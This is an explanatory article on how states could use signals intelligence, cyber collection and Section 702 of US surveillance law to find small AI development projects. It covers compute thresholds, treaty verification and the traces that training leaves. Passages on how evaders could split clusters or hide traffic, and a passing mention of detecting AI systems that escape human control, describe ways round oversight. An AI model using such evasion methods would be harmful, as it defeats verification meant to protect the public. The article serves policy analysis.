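# Signals and cyber intelligence collection against small AI development efforts

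## Small AI projects and the reasons to search for them

Signals intelligence is intelligence that a state obtains from communications and other electronic signals. States have long used it to follow foreign armies, weapons programmes and armed groups. In 2025 several researchers in AI policy proposed also using it to find out who is developing advanced AI, either to check that others keep an agreement to limit it or to watch a rival who might develop it first. The largest developers are easy to find, but efforts that use only a rack or two of servers, or that rent their computers, are harder to detect.

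### Training and the size of a project

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters or weights. A computer sets these during training by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text or other data. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference.

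Training an AI model consists of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, so researchers measure a training run by its total number of operations, or FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Specialised AI chips do the arithmetic, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparing them.

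A frontier AI laboratory needs many chips and many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and puts the frontier in early 2025 near hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so the largest sites consume as much as a small city. Their substations, transmission lines and waste heat show up in satellite images.

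A small AI project is an effort to build advanced AI with tens to hundreds of AI chips, few staff and no dedicated large data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a start-up or a university group could afford. Projects of this size are much harder to detect by the usual outward signs. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100s or their equivalent and somewhat useful at 1,000, but they list no use for it at 100. They list no use for electricity monitoring even at 1,000.

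### Interception, network exploitation and compelled disclosure

The remaining information is about what the project's people write, store and send, and a state can collect it in three ways. Interception means copying communications as they travel over cables, radio or satellite links, and it works only where the traffic crosses a point that the state can tap. Network exploitation means covertly entering computers or networks to copy information without damaging them, and it works only where the target's defences have a gap. Compelled disclosure means legally ordering a company, such as an email service or a cloud provider, to hand over data it holds or can reach, and it works only where a company with the data is under the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

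All three can yield content, meaning the message itself, or metadata, meaning who communicated with whom, when, from where and how much. If two engineers discuss the design of a training run by email, the text of their emails is content. The facts that they write to each other every night and that one of them has just moved several terabytes to a rented cluster are metadata. Encryption often hides content but leaves much of the metadata exposed. That metadata alone may not identify an AI project, because it could also fit an animation studio or a genetics laboratory.

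Targeted collection starts with a selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number that picks out one person's communications. Bulk collection gathers data without first naming targets. An unknown small project is hard to find with either method, because nobody has a selector for it yet and its traffic looks ordinary in bulk data. A search would therefore usually need a tip from another source, such as a chip sale or an informant. It would also need a legal basis, which in the United States depends heavily on whether the target is a foreigner abroad.

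### Could a small project be dangerous?

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, makes the most radical argument that a small project could build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all mental work. Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, expects large language models (LLMs), which run today's chatbots, to fall short of superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns as the brain does, to reach it. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex looks like a single learning algorithm repeated many times, its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple method of learning exists and that nobody has found it yet.

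He guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need roughly one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch, and a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. He cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are cheap to obtain and, in his view, nearly impossible for a government to track. He guesses that reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of further work after the method first looks relevant. Once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could use it.

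The compute figure is the weakest part of the argument. Byrnes does not defend it in the essay and refers readers to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound. He also acknowledges there that a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude higher. Even if the bound is right, it applies to an efficient design, and the first working design may be far from efficient.

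One commenter on the 2025 essay expects the first version of any new method to be weak and wasteful, and probably to be combined with LLMs at massive scale. The commenter predicts that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. For comparison, the commenter estimates that a Go program like DeepMind's AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. Another commenter adds that evolution builds by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must contain many parts that were each useful alone, though one of them could still supply most of the value. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system will do nothing impressive until it is almost complete.

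The dispute affects how much warning an intelligence agency would get. If the critics are right, the first alarming system appears in a large data centre, and small projects become a concern later, as imitators. If Byrnes is right, the agency gets no such warning. But it would have to search among tens of thousands of possible developers with ordinary hardware, which is as much a reason to doubt that a search would work as to start one. Byrnes is pessimistic about regulation for the same reason. His premise that LLMs will stall can be tested, and in 2025 he expected the answer quite soon. One benchmark he sets is an AI that founds a company and builds it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

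A second reason for concern, which doesn't depend on a new kind of AI, is that reaching a given level of capability takes less and less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this reduction, when it comes from better algorithms or data, as software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects three estimates of how long the compute requirement takes to halve, which are about 8, 6 and 7½ months. These estimates agree less closely than the figures suggest, because the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the third comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which studied the price of running models, not of training them.

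MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate. Scher and colleagues are also at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Based on models from 2023 to 2025, the paper estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year, against about threefold in the standard earlier estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that two models drive the result, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. According to the commenter, their makers used large amounts of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models could match them with far less. Without those two, the commenter expects the method to give something like the older figure. The choice of rate changes the planning horizon considerably. A capability that requires 10²⁵ FLOP now would require 10²² in a little over six years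 at threefold a year, or in two and a half years at sixteenfold.

A small project can also avoid most of the expense by starting from a model someone else has trained and published. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they assume that the weights of many will be openly available. They see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but they do see a way to prevent large modifications. This is the most immediate of the three routes because it doesn't depend on a scientific discovery or on costs falling, though it is unclear how much a few dozen chips could improve a published model.

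The best recent evidence for the opposite view, that dangerous capability will keep requiring large compute, is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In ablation experiments on small models, the team removed one innovation at a time and measured the loss. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and others they drew from the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the gain comes from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger, according to the team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

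If that is right, a developer with a hundred chips gains little from the improvements that made frontier training efficient, and part of what looks like better software comes from using larger computers. The research group Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that this pattern is moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research will fail without limits on compute, but only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a misleading guide to future ones.

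These findings concern pre-training today's kind of model. They cannot rule out undiscovered methods, and they have little relevance to projects that start from published weights. The evidence still suggests that the first system at a new level of capability will come from a large data centre. Small projects are more likely to matter as followers, which would reach that level some years later and in far greater numbers.

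### What the proposals ask of intelligence agencies

Most of these proposals borrow their terms from arms control. National technical means are technologies, typically satellites and radar, that a state owns and uses to check from a distance whether others are complying with a treaty. Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them alone for verification.

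*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to apply the idea to AI, gives signals and cyber collection almost no role. It describes ten methods, five of which a state could use without the other side's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It mentions espionage as a way to obtain data from an electricity grid. It also lists keeping the organisation small among the ways to defeat a whistleblower scheme, a weakness that bears directly on small projects.

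*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave spying a central role. It expects states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner lasting dominance, a stand-off it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Espionage is the first step on its escalation ladder, because a state has to know what to disable. The targets include developers' workplace communications, personal devices and facilities. The paper asserts that a single undisclosed flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. That may hold for a firm with hundreds of staff using commercial software, but it is a poor guide to how easily a state could spy on five people who are trying to hide.

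Hendrycks and colleagues have large data centres in mind. For terrorists and other small actors, they rely mainly on tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a stand-off of this kind is stable only while states can see each other's projects, which is likely while frontier training takes many thousands of chips but could change.

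Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. The sixth is national intelligence, including human, signals and cyber intelligence. It has precedents, and a state may be able to use it without the other side's cooperation, but they call it more adversarial, hard for third parties to check, and of "unclear effectiveness". It depends on how difficult it is for a large group to keep a secret, and a small project involves few people. They leave small-scale computing out of their scope, partly to avoid intrusion into ordinary people's machines, and they doubt that methods based on personnel would be robust where only a few people take part. They add that AI may itself reduce the number of staff a developer needs.

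The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. This hardware limit reinforces the training limits, because 16 H100s at full rated speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

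The draft's definition of national technical means explicitly includes cyber and signals capabilities. Each party would use these means to check on the others, and would agree not to interfere with the others' use of them or obstruct it by deliberate concealment. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort built on their existing intelligence services. Credible information could lead the coalition's Executive Council to call for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would then have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft describes a strong need for intelligence on projects in countries outside the agreement and encourages cooperation against them. It imposes no duty to spy, on the reasoning that states would already have enough motive.

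A group with ten H100s, the scale that Byrnes has in mind, falls below the treaty's cluster limit and need not declare anything. It could still break the separate ban on research that advances towards superintelligence, but an agency would have to find out what the group was working on, which it could not do by counting chips. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large secret effort, but they concede that a smaller one "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Their appendix rates eleven methods of locating chips by cluster size, from supply-chain records to sting operations, but includes neither signals nor cyber collection. The proposal that relies most openly on such collection therefore gives no estimate of what that collection would find at a hundred chips, or at sixteen.

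These are researchers' proposals, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement did not exist when they published it in November 2025. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures between the United States and China. Neither the proposals nor the absence of a treaty shows whether any government has publicly given its own agencies the narrower task of looking for small AI projects. A state could assign that task without a treaty and without announcing it.

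## Traces a small project leaves

An agency with that task would begin with the records that a project's ordinary work creates. Other organisations hold most of them: the job site that ran an advertisement, the bank that paid a chip supplier, the platform that supplied the training data. Each holds only some of the records, and few have any reason to connect them with AI.

### From the first hire to the finished model

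| Stage | Typical traces | Who holds them | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Advertisements, messages to candidates, payroll, visa applications | Job sites, email providers, banks, governments | Messages until someone deletes them; payroll and visa files for years |
| Buying chips | Invoice, payment, delivery and customs papers | Seller, bank, shipper, customs service | Usually years, because of tax and trade rules |
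| Renting chips | Account details, payments, hours of use | Cloud provider, bank | Bills for years; technical logs often for much less |
| Data and code | Downloads, accounts on code-sharing sites, domain registrations | Hosting platforms, registrars | Download logs for weeks to years; public code indefinitely |
| Training | Power use, progress logs, traffic between sites | Electricity company, logging service, internet provider | Meter readings for years; traffic records briefly, if anyone keeps them |
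| Testing | Benchmark downloads, queries to commercial models | Hosting platforms, AI companies | Depends on company policy |
| Moving the model | One large transfer, or a public release | Storage or internet provider, hosting platform | Transfer records briefly; a public release indefinitely |

Companies choose many of these periods themselves and national laws set others, so the last column gives only typical ranges. Cloud providers differ just as much in what they record about their customers.

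Recruitment can give agencies names to search for. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposes keeping track of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a search that starts from such people, in which agencies would identify the individuals and organisations most likely to do forbidden research. They could then examine communications, look for payments that suggest hiring or chip rental, and interview researchers and those close to them. This would give agencies the selectors they otherwise lack when searching for an unknown project. It works less well for the smallest projects, because five friends can agree to work together without advertising, and far more people can adapt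 a published model than can design a frontier one.

Buying chips leaves firmer evidence, because the seller, the bank and often a customs service each keep a record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a covert project might leave a substantial money trail, which is reasonable for the national programmes it considers. It applies less well to a purchase of sixteen H100s, about a millionth of the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

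Getting data and code also leaves traces. Prime Intellect, a company that organises AI training across computers with many different owners, trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on five public datasets, according to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. A small project would probably use public datasets too, because collecting that much text afresh is slow. The platform that hosts the data then has a record of the downloader's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the time and size of the download, and often an account name. Training software leaves further traces when it automatically downloads other software. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, includes public code repositories and domain registrations among the things that open-source intelligence can track.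 A project can easily leave these traces, but they are hard to interpret because students, companies and hobbyists download the same files.

During training, many developers send a running log to an online service that charts the model's progress. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, lets anyone follow a model's training live, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the team posts its code, data recipe, settings and failed experiments on the code-sharing site GitHub and the logging service Weights & Biases. A private team that uses the same services stores much the same record there, hidden from the public but possibly obtainable by legal order. Before the main run, the Marin team trained four smaller models with about 1% of the final computation, to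 check that training would stay stable. A bill for rented computing would also show such a series, as short jobs of growing size followed by a very long one. This pattern is clearer evidence that a team is training a new model than the bill's total is.

Testing and post-training involve many short jobs and more downloads. INTELLECT-1's developers ran eight standard benchmarks on the base model. They then did 24 more training runs, made 16 merged versions, and ran more benchmarks on the result. They also used the outputs of Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model from Meta. A team that queries a hosted copy of such a model gives the host a copy of its questions.

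The finished model is small compared with the data. The weights of INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect model with 32 billion parameters, take up 62 GB, according to Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) in *INTELLECT-2*. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about eight minutes, and someone can carry them on a portable drive without leaving a network trace. Using the model may reveal it later. Baker and colleagues suggest that public information could reveal a forbidden system through its economic, scientific or military effects.

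### Sixteen chips for six months

Sixteen H100s, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, make a convenient test case. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second at its peak. Real training falls short of this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. INTELLECT-1 reached 43% of the peak when its servers ran without exchanging anything and 36% to 41% when they did, so 40% is a fair assumption:

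16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by this rate. The costs below are based on a rent of $2.74 per chip-hour and a power draw of 20 kW.

| Size of run | Duration | Rent | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | $19,000 | 8,800 kWh |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | $190,000 | 88,000 kWh |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | $1.9 million | 880,000 kWh |

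Pre-training on sixteen chips produces a weak model by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP and rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from the same period. Sixteen chips would take about 110 days to do that much computation. They would take more than 13 years to match Marin's run, which used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on eleven racks of newer Nvidia chips. A project this small therefore has a strong reason to start from published weights. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect took the published model QwQ-32B and improved its mathematics and programming in about two weeks, though it used more than 800 machines.

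Together, the two servers that hold sixteen chips draw about 20 kW. That is less than one fast charger for electric cars at full output, and a supermarket uses several times more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists two of the largest AI sites, OpenAI's in Abilene and xAI's Colossus, at 240 MW and 350 MW, which is 12,000 to 17,500 times the small project's load.

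A training project's power use might stand out more for its steadiness than its size, since training runs day and night while most businesses use less power at night. Baker and colleagues note that power draw may help distinguish developing a model from its everyday use. But cold stores and ordinary server rooms also draw power steadily. If an agency already suspected a particular building, it could roughly estimate FLOP from the energy used there, as Wasil and colleagues propose for data centres, though they add that detecting smaller violations may need more precise measurement.

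H100 rents vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Amazon's cloud service listed $5.97 at about the same time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, so it costs between $190,000 and $420,000. At the lowest price, the monthly bill is $32,000, roughly what an American company pays for two or three software engineers. Many start-ups spend more than that on cloud computing. An agency that set a spending threshold would also have to keep changing it as rents changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rents by the spring of 2026.

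For a six-month project, renting chips is cheaper than buying them. The $500,000 that sixteen chips cost in 2025 would pay for about sixteen months of renting the same number at $2.74 per chip-hour. Renting also makes the project easier to find than buying would, because the provider has records of its use.

The training data is probably the largest transfer such a project makes. A 4-terabyte dataset would hold about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at roughly four bytes each, as many as INTELLECT-1 used. Downloading it over a 1-gigabit line takes about nine hours, and a video production company can send as much in an overnight backup. The download can also be spread out. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes another training run over the internet, in which participants fetched new data in the background as they used up the old. Over six months, 4 terabytes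 averages 2 megabits per second, less than one high-definition video stream.

### Traffic between sites

Two servers in one room exchange data over their own cables, so training on them needn't create any internet traffic. Training one model in several places does create traffic between the sites. Developers do this to pool chips they couldn't gather on one site. Under a treaty, someone might also do it to keep every site below the reporting limit.

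In the usual arrangement, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The copies drift apart unless the sites regularly combine their changes. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips inside a data centre do this several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

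DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, gets round the problem by letting each site work alone for a set number of steps, H. Each site m then subtracts its new parameters θₘ from the shared starting parameters θ, and the M sites average these differences:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

The sites use Δ to adjust the shared model, copy the result and begin the next round. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. But because the sites do the same number of steps on similar hardware, they finish at about the same time and send their updates together, at nearly equal intervals, until training ends.

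INTELLECT-1 followed this pattern. Up to fourteen eight-chip servers on three continents computed for 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then exchanged updates. The median exchange took 103 seconds with all servers in the United States and 469 seconds with servers spread across the world. The developers sent each number as one byte instead of four, so an update came to about 10 GB, and their averaging method made each server send nearly twice that. The run lasted 42 days and included more than 900 exchanges. Between exchanges, each server sent a short signal every two seconds to confirm it was still working. All of this traffic passed through a commercial virtual private network (VPN), which hid its content but not its timing or volume.

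Companies also copy databases and make backups on a schedule, so regular transfers are common. A backup generally goes one way, to one place, perhaps once a day. Two-way exchanges of almost 20 GB every 40 to 46 minutes, among the same machines on three continents, would be unusual. An outsider might be able to pick this pattern out of a country's traffic, but that is an inference from the timings of Jaghouar and colleagues, who measured speed and model quality.

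Reinforcement learning produces a different flow of data. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For INTELLECT-2, a central cluster sent the latest weights through relay servers to the many machines that generated the attempts. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second, and enough checked answers came back 22 to 29 minutes later. The relays kept only the last five versions of the model. Registration left longer-lasting records, because each machine had to report its hardware and IP address to a central service and enrol on a shared ledger.

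In Covenant-72B, up to twenty participants at a time contributed updates, each using at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. They computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. Each participant sent only the largest changes, compressed to about 2 GB. A full update would have been 146 times larger, or 288 GB for 72 billion parameters at four bytes each. Participants uploaded these files to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and coordinated through a public blockchain. From the blockchain, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, and others could do the same. A private group would not need a public blockchain, but it might well use similar commercial storage.

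Newer methods also change the timing of the traffic. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one at every step while training continued. This makes the data flow steadier, with lower peaks, and sites no longer wait for one another. The announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second in a simulation of eight data centres. The Google team also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. An observer would no longer see the telltale bursts, but every site would be in constant contact with the same central computer.

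*SPICE* (2026) introduces a decentralised training method in which each computer sends a smaller part of its update to more partners. When bandwidth is tight, this trains better models than sending a larger part to fewer partners. Each link carries less traffic, but an agency that discovered one site could follow its links to more of the others.

A small project that can put its chips in one room gains little from any of this. By Epoch AI's reading of the research, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo sets training back as much as losing a third of the compute. The greater worry is a large project split into many small pieces. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that visibility makes single data centres attractive for AI governance, and a project split this way would lack that visibility.

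MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies a loophole of this kind in the institute's own draft treaty. An evader could collect thousands of chips in groups below the limit and, if inspectors found one group, deny wrongdoing. The post therefore adds a limit of 1,280 GB on a cluster's chip memory, equal to that of sixteen H100s. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Baker and colleagues likewise expect a very dispersed network to involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk. The post concedes that VPNs and misleading traffic would make it difficult to trace one site from another, and it relies mainly on chip records, whistleblowers and inspections.

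### Which traces escape a project's notice

A team can control some of these traces far better than others. The following order, a judgement and not a measurement, starts with those that a project creates with the least awareness:

1. Automatic connections. Software looks up addresses, fetches updates and reports errors without anyone asking it to.
2. Electricity use. The meter runs whatever the team does, and few people think of a power bill as evidence.
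3. Payment and delivery records. Buyers know about them but can't stop a seller or a bank from keeping them.
4. Staff messages and profiles. People know what they have written, but they easily forget how much the pattern of their contacts gives away.
5. Online logs, shared code and queries to commercial models. A team chooses these services for convenience and could do without most of them.
6. Traffic between sites. The engineers have to measure it constantly to make the training work.
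7. Public release of the model, which is deliberate.

This order is nearly the reverse of how much each trace reveals. Many businesses download software updates and draw 20 kW. A training log or a synchronised exchange between sites points much more strongly to AI, but a careful team can avoid both. Payments and messages are the most likely starting point because they carry names and a project can hardly do without them, since even one that never connects to a network has to get its chips from someone.

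## United States law, including Section 702

An American agency can start from a name on an invoice or an address in a job application, but which law it can use depends on the person's nationality and location. An Estonian engineer in Tallinn, an Estonian student in Boston and an American in either city come under different rules, even if all of them are working on the same model. The law also depends on whether a foreign government is behind the project, and whether the agency collects messages itself or makes a company hand them over.

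The most disputed of these laws is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. It lapsed on 12 June 2026. But existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), and the old rules apply until then.

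### Choosing an authority

An agency looking for a small AI project has four main authorities.

| Authority | Who it can target | Required purpose | Who approves | What it compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 | Mainly foreigners abroad | Foreign intelligence | The agency, under procedures from the Attorney General; no court | Nothing from private companies |
| Section 702 | Non-US persons reasonably believed to be abroad | Foreign intelligence information | A special court approves the programme each year, but not the targets | US providers must help collect the target's communications |
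| Individual FISA order | Foreign powers and their agents, including Americans | Foreign intelligence, as a significant purpose | The same court, target by target | Named companies or people must assist; a separate order permits a physical search |
| Criminal warrant | Any account or place likely to hold evidence of a crime | Evidence of that crime | A judge or magistrate | A provider must hand over stored content, or occupants must admit the searchers |

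Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the general charter of the American intelligence agencies. It covers most of what they collect abroad by their own means, such as a tap on a foreign cable or covert entry into a foreign server. It gives them no power over companies, so it helps little when the evidence is in an American email account and the provider will not hand it over voluntarily.

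Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, limits the purposes of all American signals intelligence, including collection under Section 702. It lets agencies study foreign organisations that may threaten national security, which could include an AI developer. It forbids them to take foreign trade secrets in order to give American companies a commercial advantage. An agency could therefore copy a foreign laboratory's training recipe to judge how dangerous the next model will be, but not to help an American competitor. The order also restricts the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, including countering espionage, weapons proliferation and cyber attacks. Monitoring AI development is not one of the six. The President can add a purpose, and can keep the addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

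An individual FISA order is the only one of the three intelligence authorities that allows the government to target someone inside the United States. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use the account or line to be monitored. An agency would find this test hard to meet if it knew only that a project had bought chips.

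The FBI can use a national security letter to demand some bank and subscriber records without going to a judge. These records reveal less than messages do. The letter must relate to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, so a private AI project does not qualify on its own, even though its payments are among the best leads for finding it.

Section 702 is the easiest legal authority for an agency to use against a foreign team that uses American email and cloud services, because the team does not have to be suspected of a crime or connected to a foreign government, and the companies have to cooperate.

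### How Section 702 works

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence begin the process by jointly writing a certification. It describes a category of foreign intelligence the government wants and lists no names. The certification comes with targeting procedures, which govern whose communications the agencies may collect; minimisation procedures, which limit what they keep and share about Americans; and querying procedures, which control later searches of the data.

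The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal judges, checks that the certification is complete and that the procedures comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It can approve the programme for up to a year or order the government to fix it. The court does not decide whether there is probable cause for individual targets (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

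Agency analysts then choose the targets. Each target must be a non-US person who reasonably appears to be outside the United States and from whom the agency expects to obtain foreign intelligence. To target the Tallinn engineer's email account, an analyst would have to explain what intelligence it is likely to contain. The target must also meet a need under the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which the President and senior officials use to set the agencies' priorities. The analyst may not target the engineer as a pretext for reading an American colleague's messages, a practice known as reverse targeting.

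The government estimates that it had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, about a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A target can be a person or a group. A fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats lists spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers as typical examples. The published total does not show whether any targets were AI developers.

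Once a certification is in force, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can send directives to providers. A directive obliges a company to provide the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and to keep the collection secret. Many directives go to email and cloud companies, and some go to the operators of major internet cables. A company can challenge a directive before the surveillance court. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to order compliance, and defying that order risks a penalty for contempt. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites Apple's list of what a FISA order can require, which includes stored email, photographs and device backups as well as connection records. For an AI project, comparable material might be a shared folder of training plans.

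Foreign targets write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too, which they call incidental collection. Minimisation rules limit how the agencies can use and share these messages. An intelligence report would normally say that the engineer in Tallinn wrote to "a US person", without the name. The recipient of the report can ask for the name but must show a need for it. The National Security Agency (NSA) revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign attempts to break into American infrastructure.

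The last step is the query, in which an analyst searches messages that an agency has already collected. The FBI can search for an American's name or address, but since 2024 a supervisor or lawyer has had to approve the search first, and the searcher has had to record a reason. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet a duty to disclose evidence in litigation. For example, an agent could not search the messages solely for evidence of an illegal chip export. The FBI made 7,413 searches about US persons in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024.

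### Whether AI counts as foreign intelligence

All of this depends on how FISA defines foreign intelligence information. The definition has two parts, and an AI project fits much more easily under the second.

The first part covers information that helps the United States protect itself against attacks and other grave hostile acts by a foreign power or its agent; sabotage, international terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction; foreign spying; and, since 2024, international drug trafficking. The list does not include AI, and FISA's definition of weapons of mass destruction covers only explosive, incendiary and poison gas devices, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is not itself such a weapon. If a foreign power were using the model in a biological weapons programme, information about it would qualify because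 of its connection to the weapon.

The second part of the definition of foreign intelligence information covers information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory" that relates to national defence, security or foreign affairs. Information about a foreign military laboratory plainly qualifies, as does information about a company that a foreign government directs. For a private start-up abroad, the government would have to rely on the words "foreign territory". It could argue that advanced AI has military uses, that knowing who can build it bears on American security, and that information about a laboratory in another country is information about that country's territory.

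There are two objections to this. First, if every private activity abroad counts as information about foreign territory, those words exclude almost nothing. Second, foreign drug production arguably affected American security and foreign relations even before Congress explicitly added it to the definition in 2024. JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) calls the change crucial, because certifications and targeting decisions both rest on the definition. The addition could mean that the general words are narrower than they look, but it could equally mean that Congress wanted to remove doubt, as legislatures often do.

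The government probably has the stronger argument when a foreign project is large or clearly advanced, because information about non-US persons only has to *relate* to security, whereas information about a US person has to be *necessary* to it. The link to security weakens as the project shrinks. An agency can readily explain why a state-backed team with a new training method affects national security. It would have much more trouble explaining why a student with two graphics cards does, unless it accepts Byrnes's view that such hardware might be enough for superintelligence. On that view, tens of thousands of ordinary programmers would become possible targets, and a court might well doubt that the definition set any real limit.

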